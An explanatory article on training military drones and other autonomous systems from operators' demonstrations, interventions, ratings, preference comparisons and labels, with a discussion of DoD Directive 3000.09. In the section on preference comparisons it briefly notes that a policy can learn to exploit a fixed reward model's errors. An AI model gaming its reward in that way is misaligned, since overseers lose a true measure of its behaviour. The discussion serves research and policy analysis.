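# Training autonomous military systems on operators' judgements, and whose judgements should count

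## What does it mean to train a military system on operators' judgements?

Training a military system on operators' judgements means recording what skilled people decided and using the records as examples from which a computer program learns how to act. The older method is to write the rules by hand. Hand-written rules work well enough for a gun that must fire at anything flying fast towards a ship, but badly for tasks that experienced people usually do correctly without being able to state the rule they follow.

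An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, chooses some of its actions without a further human command. An operator is a person who directs, supervises or corrects such a system in use. Many of the people whose judgements enter the training data are analysts, commanders and paid annotators, who watch recordings and mark what they see but never operate a system. Here, "rater" means anyone whose judgement enters the training data, including operators.

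Most published experiments concern simulated robots or battlefield triage (sorting casualties by urgency), and few concern weapons. Official policy is mostly about weapons, so the experiments and the rules rarely cover the same kind of machine. An invented example that falls between the two is a small unarmed drone watching a road that leads to a checkpoint. Whenever a vehicle appears, the drone must report it as a threat, keep watching it, or move on to the next stretch of road. If it reports too readily, the soldiers at the checkpoint are overwhelmed by false alarms, or shoot a farmer. If it moves on too readily, an attacker gets through. Watching takes time, during which another vehicle may pass unseen.

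### From one decision to a learned behaviour

Suppose a sergeant is supervising the drone by video link. A pickup truck stops by the road with something long under a tarpaulin in its bed. She keeps the camera on it for forty seconds and then presses "report". She may have taken the object for a launcher tube, remembered an attack at the same bend a week earlier, or thought a false alarm would matter little that afternoon because a patrol was close by.

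The recording keeps only the video frames, the drone's position, the time and the button she pressed. This record of her judgement is the training signal (a signal can also be a demonstration, a correction or a rating). Engineers pool it with thousands of others and run a learning algorithm, which adjusts the numerical parameters of a program. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Months later, over a different road, the policy receives an image of a truck with a ladder under a tarpaulin, and the drone reports it. The sergeant is not there, so her judgement influences this report only to the extent that the recorded frames captured her reasons, and they never showed the nearby patrol.

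Engineers have two main methods for producing the policy. In supervised learning, the program receives observations (the frames), each paired with a person's answer ("report"). The program assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the person's choice. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to that choice. If the program gives "report" a probability of 0.2 on the sergeant's clip, the loss is 1.61; at 0.7 it is 0.36. The algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average loss over all the pairs, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because the loss measures only agreement with the person, the program scores well for answering "report" even if the tarpaulin hid a length of drainpipe.

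In reinforcement learning the program acts, usually in a simulator, and receives numerical rewards for what follows. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a whole run, so it can favour an action with an immediate drawback, such as spending forty seconds watching, if that leads to more reward later. The program doesn't need to be shown what to do, and it may find tactics that no operator has tried. Human judgement determines the reward. An engineer may set the values directly, such as minus 1 for a false alarm and minus 9 for a missed attacker. Or engineers may train a reward model, a separate learned function that predicts how highly raters would score a behaviour, and use its predictions as the reward. Either way, training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that nobody wanted.

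### Four kinds of judgement

When the sergeant pressed the button, she answered several questions at once, and only some of her answers can be checked. Ground truth is the correct answer used to check a judgement, where one exists.

Whether the truck is armed is a judgement of fact. It has a ground truth, because somebody could lift the tarpaulin and look. In practice most vehicles drive away without being checked, so the right answer usually isn't recorded.

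Flying the approach, or holding the camera steady on a truck that keeps going behind trees, takes a judgement of skill. Two good pilots will move the controls differently and both succeed, so there is no single correct movement to compare against. The results can still be measured, such as whether the drone kept the truck in view, how much battery it used, and whether it hit anything.

A judgement of value concerns whether a risk is worth taking, and it has no ground truth. An operator makes one implicitly when choosing whether to report the truck or move on (leaving aside the option to keep watching). Let *p* be the probability that the truck is armed, *F* the harm of a false alarm and *M* the harm of a missed attacker, and assume that correct choices do no harm. Reporting then has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and moving on has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, so reporting is better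 when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). An operator who thinks a missed attacker is nine times as bad as a false alarm should report at anything above 10%, while one who thinks it is only twice as bad should wait for 33%. If both see a truck that they agree is 30% likely to be armed, the first will report it and the second will move on. The record will contain two conflicting labels and no sign that the operators agreed on the probability.

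Whether the truck may lawfully be attacked is a legal judgement. It depends on facts and, where civilians are near, on weighing harm to them against military advantage. A legal adviser or a court can give an authoritative answer, but that answer is also a judgement, and it may come years later or never. Machines are furthest from making this kind of judgement. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025) finds it easier to imagine proving that a system can target enemy ships or planes accurately than proving that it can decide, without human intervention, whether an individual is a combatant and so a lawful target. Horowitz's Pentagon office rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons, and he favours using more of them.

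In the field these judgements often belong to different people. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. The AI functions that the paper calls routine in Ukraine are target recognition and navigation assistance, which correspond to judgements of fact and skill. A training set that keeps only the final decision to strike combines all four kinds of judgement, and a program that learns from it cannot separate them.

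### Bias and noise

Raters also make two kinds of error, which need different remedies. Bias is error in the same direction across cases or raters. Noise is unwanted scatter, either between raters or in one rater's judgements of the same case on different days. Suppose two crews of five watch the clip of the truck and estimate its distance from the checkpoint, which a later survey puts at 400 metres.

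| | Estimates (metres) | Average | Bias | Noise (standard deviation) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 460, 480, 500, 520, 540 | 500 | +100 | 28 | 10,800 |
| Crew B | 280, 340, 400, 460, 520 | 400 | 0 | 85 | 7,200 |

The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, which gives 10,000 + 800 for Crew A and 0 + 7,200 for Crew B. Crew A's members agree closely with one another but are further from the truth. Averaging cancels Crew B's errors, but it does not remove Crew A's bias, even with more raters who share the same habit. A program trained by supervised learning to minimise squared error on Crew A's estimates will learn to answer 500 metres.

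Without the survey, an engineer would see only the spread, and would probably prefer Crew A. Engineers are usually in this position when nobody has followed up on judgements of fact. Judgements of value are harder still, because no survey could reveal an equivalent of the 400 metres. If two commanders set different thresholds for reporting a truck, an engineer can see the scatter, but calling it noise assumes that the commanders should have agreed.

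### Judgement in use and judgement on record

A person can exercise judgement while a system is in use, when they know the specific mission and road and can refuse. They can also record a judgement for a machine to apply later in their absence. Discussions of human control over weapons often conflate the two.

Two of Horowitz's examples help separate judgements about a particular fight from judgements used as training data. One is the US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships at close range. A human normally controls it directly, but the operator can switch it to an automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a person can track. The other is a hypothetical air-to-air missile with AI targeting. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and it then finds its own target and cannot be recalled. In both cases, somebody made a decision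 about a particular fight, even though the machine handled the last step. If the missile's software learned to recognise aircraft from images that annotators had labelled two years earlier, those labels are also human judgements and help determine what the missile hits, but the annotators made no decision about the fight.

Deveraux (2026) argues in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, that humans always control autonomous weapons, because humans design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, complains in *The End of the Loop* that talk of a "human in the loop" ignores human involvement before a weapon is used and sets no standard for the quality of that involvement. Both are right that the last button-press gets too much attention. A label made calmly, with time to replay the video, may well be better than a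 decision made by an exhausted operator at night.

Even if designing a weapon amounts to controlling it, it does not follow that a weapon trained on good operators carries human judgement inside it. An annotator has not seen the truck now on the road, may not know what the labels are for, and cannot withdraw them when circumstances change. Deveraux does not draw that conclusion. His framework requires certified planners, a commander's authorisation, restrictions on targets and situations, and investigation of mishaps, and most of this is the work of people responsible for a particular mission.

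### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase could be read either way. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

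Several requirements accompany the phrase. Weapons must pass realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. They must complete engagements within a time and area consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions or, if they cannot, break off or seek further operator input. The military departments must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Purely semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised defences of ships and bases are exempt from this review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for urgent military need.

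The directive's omissions matter just as much for training. Its glossary does not define "appropriate". Horowitz points out that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, places no limits on research or prototyping, and does not require a human in the loop. He takes human judgement to mean an informed human decision before the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. DiNapoli wants the department to adopt "meaningful human control" as its standard for targeting, to be secured at several stages of development and use. Horowitz reports that the US government has consistently opposed that phrase, arguing that it implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet.

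No provision specifies whose judgements a developer should train on, but a few bear on the matter indirectly. Relevant personnel must be able to audit the data sources. Tests must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. A weapon that has passed senior review needs another if its algorithms change so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval, so retraining on the judgements of a different group of operators could, in principle, require a new review. The most natural reading of the text is that developers may train on recorded judgements, but that these cannot by themselves satisfy the human-judgement requirement, because it concerns what commanders and operators, not annotators, are able to do.

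The directive does not cover the drone over the road, because it excludes unarmed platforms. If the same policy were installed on an armed drone, where it would cue targets to an operator, the directive would apply, but it probably wouldn't require the senior review. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover any software able to select and engage targets, including software that directs other machines. Even that definition might not cover a drone that only reports, no matter how much a strike depended on the report.

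The Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets cover some of the gap, but they come from a 2021 memo that does not have the force of a department instruction. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

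The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which, according to CSIS, orders an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would mitigate the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over force (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged tighter definitions rather than a wholesale rewrite. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The duties described above come from the January 2023 text, and a new text could change any of them, including the phrase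 about human judgement.

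## How can an operator's judgement be turned into a training signal?

The sergeant who supervises the checkpoint drone could pass on her judgement in five ways, each of which produces a different record. She could fly the drone herself, take over when it makes a mistake, rate it as it flies, choose between two clips of its behaviour, or label recorded video.

| Form | What the sergeant does | What the computer stores |
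|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Flies the drone and points its camera for a whole run | Every observation, paired with her control inputs |
| Intervention | Watches the drone fly itself and takes the controls when it goes wrong | Observations and control inputs from the moments when she had control |
| Real-time rating | Scores the drone's behaviour as it happens | Each score and its time, with the observations and actions just before it |
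| Preference comparison | Watches two short clips and picks the better one | Both clips and her choice |
| Label on recorded footage | Marks what a frame shows, or what the drone should have done | The frame and her mark |

*Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) sorts methods of learning from people by who controls the machine. The human has full control during a demonstration, shares it during interventions, and gives it up when only evaluating. Operators can provide comparisons and labels without a drone in the air.

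The experiments on these methods used video games, simulated robots and aircraft, and a few small unarmed drones. None of them trained a weapon.

### Demonstrations

In behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from a demonstration, the training algorithm looks for a policy whose outputs match the operator's. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, use this loss:

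L(θ) = Σₜ ‖π(sₜ; θ) − aₜ‖²

Here sₜ is what the drone observed at step t, aₜ is the operator's control input at that step, and π(sₜ; θ) is the input the policy would have given with parameters θ. The algorithm squares the difference between the two inputs at each step, adds up the squares and adjusts θ to make the total smaller. *RaCIL* (2024), a paper on multi-drone obstacle avoidance, uses the same formula with a factor of one half, which doesn't change the best θ. For choices between buttons, such as "report" and "move on", engineers would normally use the logarithmic loss instead.

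Every recorded step counts equally in this sum, so ten minutes over an empty road outweigh the three seconds in which the sergeant swung the camera back to the truck, although those seconds probably show more of her skill.

Squared error also fails when there are two good answers. Suppose she passes a tree on the left in half her runs (−1 on the joystick) and on the right in the other half (+1), and the drone's observations just beforehand are the same each time. A policy that always goes left has an average squared error of 2. A policy that always outputs 0 has an average of 1, so training favours flying straight ahead into the tree.

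Demonstrations suit judgements of skill, because the sergeant doesn't have to explain how she keeps a truck in view. They record her judgements of fact, value and law only through her actions. If she watches for forty seconds before reporting, she may have doubted the camera image or feared a false alarm.

Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer the operator's missing reasons by searching for a reward function under which her behaviour would have been the best available. Waytowich and colleagues point out that different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, so the search has no unique answer. More demonstrations help only if they include situations in which different candidate reasons would have led her to different actions.

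Demonstration also takes the most operator time, because the operator must perform the whole task repeatedly until the recordings cover enough situations. Waytowich and colleagues cite a self-driving experiment that used about a hundred hours of human driving to teach a program to steer from camera images. Demonstration can't be used for tasks that nobody can do.

Recent work on military aircraft still starts from demonstrations, but does not always use behaviour cloning. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used real pilot data from Turkish Aerospace to train agents (programs that act in an environment) to fly aerobatics in a simulated jet trainer. Each agent earned reward for replicating an exemplar pilot's actions, and practised from a wider range of starting conditions than a single recorded flight can provide. The paper reports that the agents flew manoeuvres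 more precisely than real pilots, but that longer manoeuvres took more training and produced more errors. The agents are intended to help teach student pilots, so the evidence concerns skill at set manoeuvres rather than decisions in combat.

### Interventions

An operator who steps in only when something goes wrong can focus on the situations that the policy handles badly. Intervening like this is the second stage of the Cycle-of-Learning, which Waytowich and colleagues modelled on the way people teach each other. A person first demonstrates the task, then corrects the machine as it tries, then only evaluates it. In the last stage, the machine practises alone by reinforcement learning, using a reward model learned from the earlier stages. The machine could move to the next stage when its performance passes a threshold, when the human has no more time to give, or when its actions have a higher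 expected return than the human's. The 2018 paper was a proposal without experiments.

Goecks and colleagues then tested the first two stages at the US Army Research Laboratory. Four participants taught a simulated quadrotor to land on a small platform on top of a ground vehicle. The policy received the drone's position and motion, along with the landing pad's location and apparent size in the camera image, and controlled roll, pitch, yaw and throttle. A landing counted as successful if it was within half a metre of the platform's centre.

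Each participant trained policies in 4, 8, 12 and 20 episodes, under three conditions: demonstrations only, interventions only, or demonstrations for the first half and interventions for the second. To intervene, the participant held down a trigger on the joystick and flew, while the computer added the observations and control inputs to the training set. A separate process kept retraining the policy by behaviour cloning on all the data collected so far, so participants could see the effect of a correction soon after making it. The researchers then ran each policy 100 times.

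After 20 episodes, the combined method landed successfully 90.25% of the time, compared with 76.25% for demonstrations alone. After eight episodes, the rates were 74.75% and 54%. Interventions alone did worst, because the policy began with random movements and the participants had no sensible behaviour to correct. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, rewarded only for a successful landing, failed to learn the four-control task in 1,000 episodes.

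A plausible reason combined training did better than demonstrations alone is that it includes more examples of recovery. A competent pilot rarely drifts far off course, so a policy that only copies her demonstrations sees few examples of how to get back. When the policy flies, it makes its own mistakes, and the human shows it how to correct them. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because there were only four participants and the standard errors were as high as nine percentage points.

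The researchers also report that after 20 episodes the combined method had needed about 1,575 recorded samples, 37.79% fewer than demonstrations. If the computer stored a sample each time the drone acted, 10.5 times a second, that is two and a half minutes of human control, compared with about four for demonstrations. Interventions reduced the amount of flying far more clearly than the amount of attention, because the participant still had to watch the drone throughout all 20 episodes. The researchers list this need for constant supervision as a limitation.

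On the checkpoint road, the sergeant would let the drone patrol by itself. She would take the controls when it lost a truck behind trees, or override it when it was about to move on too soon. Taking the controls corrects the drone's skill, while the override mixes her estimate of the danger with her willingness to miss an attacker. A legal adviser could also block a planned attack, but the record would contain only the block and not the reason for it.

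Unlike a low rating, an intervention shows an alternative to what the machine was doing. But interventions provide no judgement of behaviour that the operator does not interrupt. In the Army experiment, the computer stored no human signal while the policy was flying. If the sergeant leaves the drone alone for a minute, she may approve of its choices, find them tolerable, or be looking at another screen. A training method that counted her silence as approval would reinforce the drone's choices in all three cases.

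Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues at the laboratory extended the cycle further in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (2019), which joined imitation to learning from rewards. Researchers were still mixing inputs in 2025, when *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* covered human rewards, human actions and demonstrations.

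### Real-time ratings

The laboratory had already worked on a form that needs no piloting at all. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, let a person watch a program play a game and score its behaviour as good or bad while it played. A neural network learned to predict the scores from the screen images and the program's actions. For each score h, the loss was

w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

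where Ĥ(s, a) is the network's predicted score for taking action a in situation s. The weight w is the assumed probability that the person meant that particular action. It was above zero only for actions between 0.2 and 4 seconds before the score, to allow for human reaction time. The program then always chose the action with the highest predicted score. It did no planning of its own, so the person's scores had to allow for later consequences.

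The test was the Atari game Bowling. Nine people each played two games themselves, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a program for fifteen minutes, typically giving it about 1,000 scores. On average, the programs overtook their trainers after seven minutes. By the end, six of the nine programs played better than their trainers and the other three played about as well. Two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, also given fifteen minutes, learned nothing useful.

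So a person can teach a skill she doesn't have, provided she can recognise it. But a good result is easy to recognise in bowling. The researchers noticed that people tended to wait until the pins had fallen before giving a score, so they were often rating a result they could count. The sergeant rarely finds out what was under the tarpaulin, and would have to rate the drone's report by how accurate it seems.

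In the successor, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, a group from Duke University and the Army laboratory replaced separate scores with a continuous one. The person hovers a mouse over a scale, and its position at every moment becomes a number. The computer shifts the number back by a second or two to allow for delay, and adds it to whatever reward the game itself provides:

r = r(human) + r(environment)

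Because the rating is now a reward, the reinforcement-learning algorithm can add up the ratings it expects in the future, which Deep TAMER did not do. Meanwhile, a second network learns to imitate the person's ratings. When the person leaves, this network serves as the reward model so that training can continue.

Fifty people with no previous training in the tasks each gave ten minutes of feedback on three games: a modified version of Bowling, a search for treasure in a maze, and a chase through a maze after a hiding opponent. In the two maze games, the program could see only what it had explored, and its own rewards were sparse (plus 10 for reaching the goal and minus 1 for every step). GUIDE's success rate in these games was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of the same reinforcement-learning algorithm without human feedback, and it matched that algorithm's performance in half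 the training time. After two minutes of feedback, its agents were exploring more of the maze. In Bowling, all the methods scored about the same.

GUIDE also beat an updated Deep TAMER by up to 50 points in the maze games. Some of that gap may have little to do with the mouse, because GUIDE learned from the game's own rewards as well as the ratings, while Deep TAMER learned only from ratings. The comparison with plain reinforcement learning is more informative, and suggests that human ratings help most when the environment provides few rewards of its own. This is true of a patrol over the road, where hours may pass before anyone learns whether a report was right.

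Ratings took only ten to fifteen minutes a person to collect in these experiments, but giving them requires unbroken attention. A rating can reflect judgements of fact, skill and value, but only as a single number. When the drone reports a truck and the sergeant moves the mouse to −0.8, she may think that the truck was harmless, that the camera was too unsteady to tell, or that the report was not worth waking the patrol for. The score also doesn't show what the drone should have done instead, such as keep watching or move on. The algorithm can learn which she prefers only by trying the alternatives and collecting more ratings. People's standards also shift as the machine improves, so the same behaviour may earn a good score early on and a poor one later.

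### Preference comparisons

Asking which of two clips is better avoids the problem of keeping a steady scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, turned such choices into a reward model. The model assigns a reward to every step of a clip, and the sum over the clip is its total score, R. The predicted probability that a rater prefers clip A to clip B is

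P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. The loss for one comparison is −ln P(A over B) if the rater chose A, and −ln P(B over A) if she chose B. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two.

Suppose that in clip A the drone keeps a truck in the centre of its view, and in clip B it loses the truck behind trees for a second. Partway through training, the reward model gives A a total of 1.2 and B a total of 0.4. Then

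P(A over B) = e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.4) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) = 0.69

If the sergeant picks A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37, and the algorithm adjusts the model to widen the gap between the scores slightly. With a gap of 2.0, the probability would be 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If she picks B, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and the algorithm makes an adjustment more than twice as strong to narrow the gap. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 0.69 to 0.67. This assumption keeps one careless click from distorting the model when the scores are far apart.

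Only the difference between the two clips' scores matters, so a comparison cannot show whether either clip was good enough. If the drone flew badly in both, the sergeant still picks one, and the record looks the same as a choice between two excellent flights. A plain choice also doesn't record how strongly she preferred one clip. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), raters could instead enter any number between 0 and 1 to show how much better the preferred clip was.

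Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the policy trained on the reward model, because a policy trained against a fixed reward model can learn to exploit the model's errors. Contractors with no special expertise watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer each comparison, so the 700 comparisons behind a typical simulated-robot task take between 35 minutes and an hour. The researchers also used about an hour of feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody knew how to write a suitable reward by hand.

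Pilots seem well suited to this kind of question. According to *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), expert fast-jet pilots know good handling when they see it but cannot directly express why. The researchers therefore fitted a reward model in the form of a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no tests that a person can read and check. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), trees with about 20 end points performed nearly as well as neural networks on several simulated handling tasks. But in those experiments a computer stood in for the pilot and made the choices using a known scoring rule. The researchers left tests with real experts to future work. Their results show that a tree can recover a rule that exists, but not that pilots' tacit preferences follow one.

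*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from simulation to a real drone. A human rater at the University of Zurich watched 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips of simulated drone flight and gave usable answers to 1,000. Labelling and training together took four hours and 43 minutes. The resulting policy flew a real 220-gram quadrotor through continuous powerloops (vertical loops under power) without further training. Another policy learned a vertical figure of eight in the same way, with no hand-written reward.

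The rater in that paper had earlier written a reward function for the powerloop, with terms for staying in the vertical plane, moving round the circle and avoiding jerky controls. Leaving out ties, the function agreed with the rater's own choices between clips only 60.7% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Merk and colleagues conclude that hand-written rewards miss what observers value, such as smoothness and timing. That probably explains part of the disagreement. But they had one rater and report no test of whether that person would make the same choices again, so some of the disagreement may be noise. If the rater saw the same pairs twice and reversed a quarter of the choices, the 60.7% figure would be much weaker evidence of a flaw in the reward function.

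To allow for unreliable choices, the researchers trained five reward models and used the spread between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Their method reached 88.4% of the score of a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward, while an earlier preference method reached 55.2%. Both percentages come from computer-generated choices that followed the hand-written reward exactly. The comparison therefore shows that the algorithm recovers a consistent preference more efficiently, but it does not measure how well the algorithm captures a person's preferences. The evidence for the human-trained policy is that it flew the loop, in a version that the rater had selected.

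Merk and colleagues also point out that a person watching a clip can judge the shape of a flight path, but not how hard the motors are working or how fast the drone is rotating about each axis. The judgement also depends on the camera angle. The sergeant comparing two patrols might prefer the one with the steadier picture, unaware that it used twice the battery.

Researchers can also convert live ratings into comparisons afterwards. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the ratings of GUIDE's fifty participants. They compared each of the ten rated moments in a window of about five seconds with every other, making 45 pairs, and recorded a tie if two ratings differed by less than 5% of the full range. A person's standard probably changes little in five seconds, so the ordering within a window should be more reliable than the raw numbers, though the conversion cannot correct careless ratings.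 Reward models trained on these pairs produced better agents than GUIDE in all three games when the ratings came from the 15 people who had done best in cognitive tests. With everyone's ratings, the method fell slightly behind GUIDE in the treasure hunt, unless the researchers pooled the raters' models.

Comparisons between clips can capture an operator's skill, and also her values if the clips show a real trade-off. The sergeant might compare a clip in which the drone reports a truck that proves harmless with one in which it lets a truck go that proves to be armed. Her choice would indicate how she weighs the two harms. But a two-second clip is too short to show such a trade-off, and longer clips lose the time the method is meant to save. Comparisons are also awkward for judgements of fact, because she can prefer the clip in which the drone reported the truck without believing that the truck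 was armed.

Air-combat research has mostly not used human pilots' judgements to train agents. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj and Schneider, 2025), from a Swiss project with the government's defence-technology office, uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to train agents to control simulated fighter jets. People can then join the simulation and fly alongside or against the trained agents, but their opinions of the agents play no part in the training the paper describes.

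### Labels on recorded footage

In the remaining form, a rater watches old video and fills in the answer the program should have given. In one version, the rater supplies corrections for a policy that has flown on its own. As Goecks and colleagues describe it, Ross and colleagues used an algorithm called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") in 2013 to teach a drone to avoid collisions. The policy learned from demonstrations and then flew the drone. Afterwards, a person watched the flight in slow motion and marked the control input they would have given at each point. The computer added these labels to the training set and retrained the policy, which then flew again.

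Like intervention, labelling gives the policy examples from its own mistakes, and the rater is under no time pressure. The drone is less safe than with intervention, because no human can take over before it hits something. Goecks and colleagues also doubt how well labels capture what a pilot means. Labels are a poor way to record skill because someone who marks "left" on a still picture, without feeling the drone respond, may not distinguish a small correction from a sharp turn.

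They are much better for facts. An analyst can replay the clip of the truck, zoom in, consult a colleague and mark the object as a ladder. If soldiers stop the truck the next day and find a launcher tube, someone can correct the label. Training minimises the same logarithmic loss as it does for the sergeant's button press. Anyone with the right training can do the work at any hour, but there is a lot of it. A ten-minute flight at 10.5 frames a second contains 6,300 frames. Labelling just one frame per second, at five seconds each, would take 50 minutes.

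A rater watching a recording cannot move the camera, so she has to judge from whatever it captured. If the sergeant had been flying, she might have circled round to see the truck's number plate, and that decision to look again is part of her skill. The label also contains only what the form asks for. If the only choices are "threat" and "no threat", the label merges the rater's estimate of the threat with her attitude to risk.

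A better form could have the operator first estimate the probability that the truck is armed, and then separately judge how much worse a missed attacker would be than a false alarm. Engineers could train the drone's recognition on the first answer and leave the reporting threshold to the commander responsible for the road.

Legal judgements are harder to separate from their context. A legal adviser could mark a clip of a truck "lawful to attack" and attach reasons, which would preserve more of the judgement than any of the other forms. But the judgement would rest partly on information the clip doesn't show, such as who was in the house behind the trees and what the attack was expected to achieve. A program trained on only the frames and the mark would tend to associate lawfulness with the truck's appearance.

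## What goes wrong when the situation keeps changing?

Recorded judgements are most useful when the system is later used in situations like those in the recording. Engineers call a difference between the two distribution shift. It can come from outside, as when attackers switch from pickup trucks to ambulances, or from a drone's own small errors, which can carry it somewhere no operator ever flew. Fast-moving events also make the record less reliable as it is being made, because operators give ratings late and change their standards. Most of the experiments on these problems used video games, a virtual dog or a small wheeled robot, and none used a weapon.

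### Which action did the operator mean?

Suppose the checkpoint drone makes ten decisions a second and the sergeant presses "bad". She needs time to see what happened, judge it and move her thumb. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the typical delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so her press could refer to any of six actions. Warnell and colleagues allowed for delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds in their bowling experiment. With that range, her press could refer to any of 38.

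Their algorithm treats every moment in the window as equally likely, so each of the 38 actions gets a weight of 1/38, or about 0.026. Suppose the only fault was swinging the camera away from the truck. After one press, the computer cannot distinguish the swing from the 37 harmless actions around it. After several hundred presses it may be able to, because steady filming also appears in windows that the sergeant rated well, while swinging away keeps appearing in the bad ones. This works only if the same actions recur alongside different ones, which may not happen on a busy road. A truck at 60 km/h covers 67 metres in four seconds, and a single window can include decisions about two different vehicles.

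MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), spreads the credit differently. It keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which each action's weight shrinks by a constant factor, λ, at every step. When the trainer gives a score, the algorithm makes the recorded actions more or less likely in proportion to their weights. With λ = 0.95, an action about 13 steps back counts half as much as the latest one.

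The researchers tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. They applied each score to the action six steps (0.198 seconds) earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. Actions before that also got credit, which faded the further back they were. For ordinary scores of +1 and −1, the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. The trainer could also give a stronger reward of +4, for which λ, the fraction of credit kept at each step back, was 0.9999. An action two minutes earlier then still gets about 70% as much credit as the most recent one, so a single +4 can reward a whole chain of behaviour, such as following a ball to a cylinder.

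A long trace suits praise for a whole manoeuvre, and a short one suits an objection to a single decision. The trainer has to choose between them while the machine is moving. A slow video link adds further delay, and if jamming makes that delay vary, no fixed window will be right.

### The same action, a different rating

Even with perfect timing, a score may not mean the same thing in June as it did in March. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square, quickly and without stepping on green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and in the first two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route, and the researchers compared how participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

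| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (walked through the green squares) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright (took the roundabout route) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (took the shortest safe route) | −10.8 | −18 |

The last two groups did not differ reliably. Participants seem to have rewarded improvement, punished the lack of it, and made few finer distinctions.

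COACH assumes that people rate in this relative way. It reads a score as an estimate of the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the total to expect from the drone's current habits. The action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose that ignoring a covered truck is worth 0, watching it for ten seconds is worth 5, and watching until the drone can identify the load is worth 10. While the drone nearly always ignores such trucks, a ten-second look has an advantage of about 5 and deserves praise. Once the drone nearly always watches until it can identify the load, the same look has an advantage of about −5. A reward model trained as if both scores measured one fixed quantity will average them to about zero, which suggests that a brief look doesn't matter.

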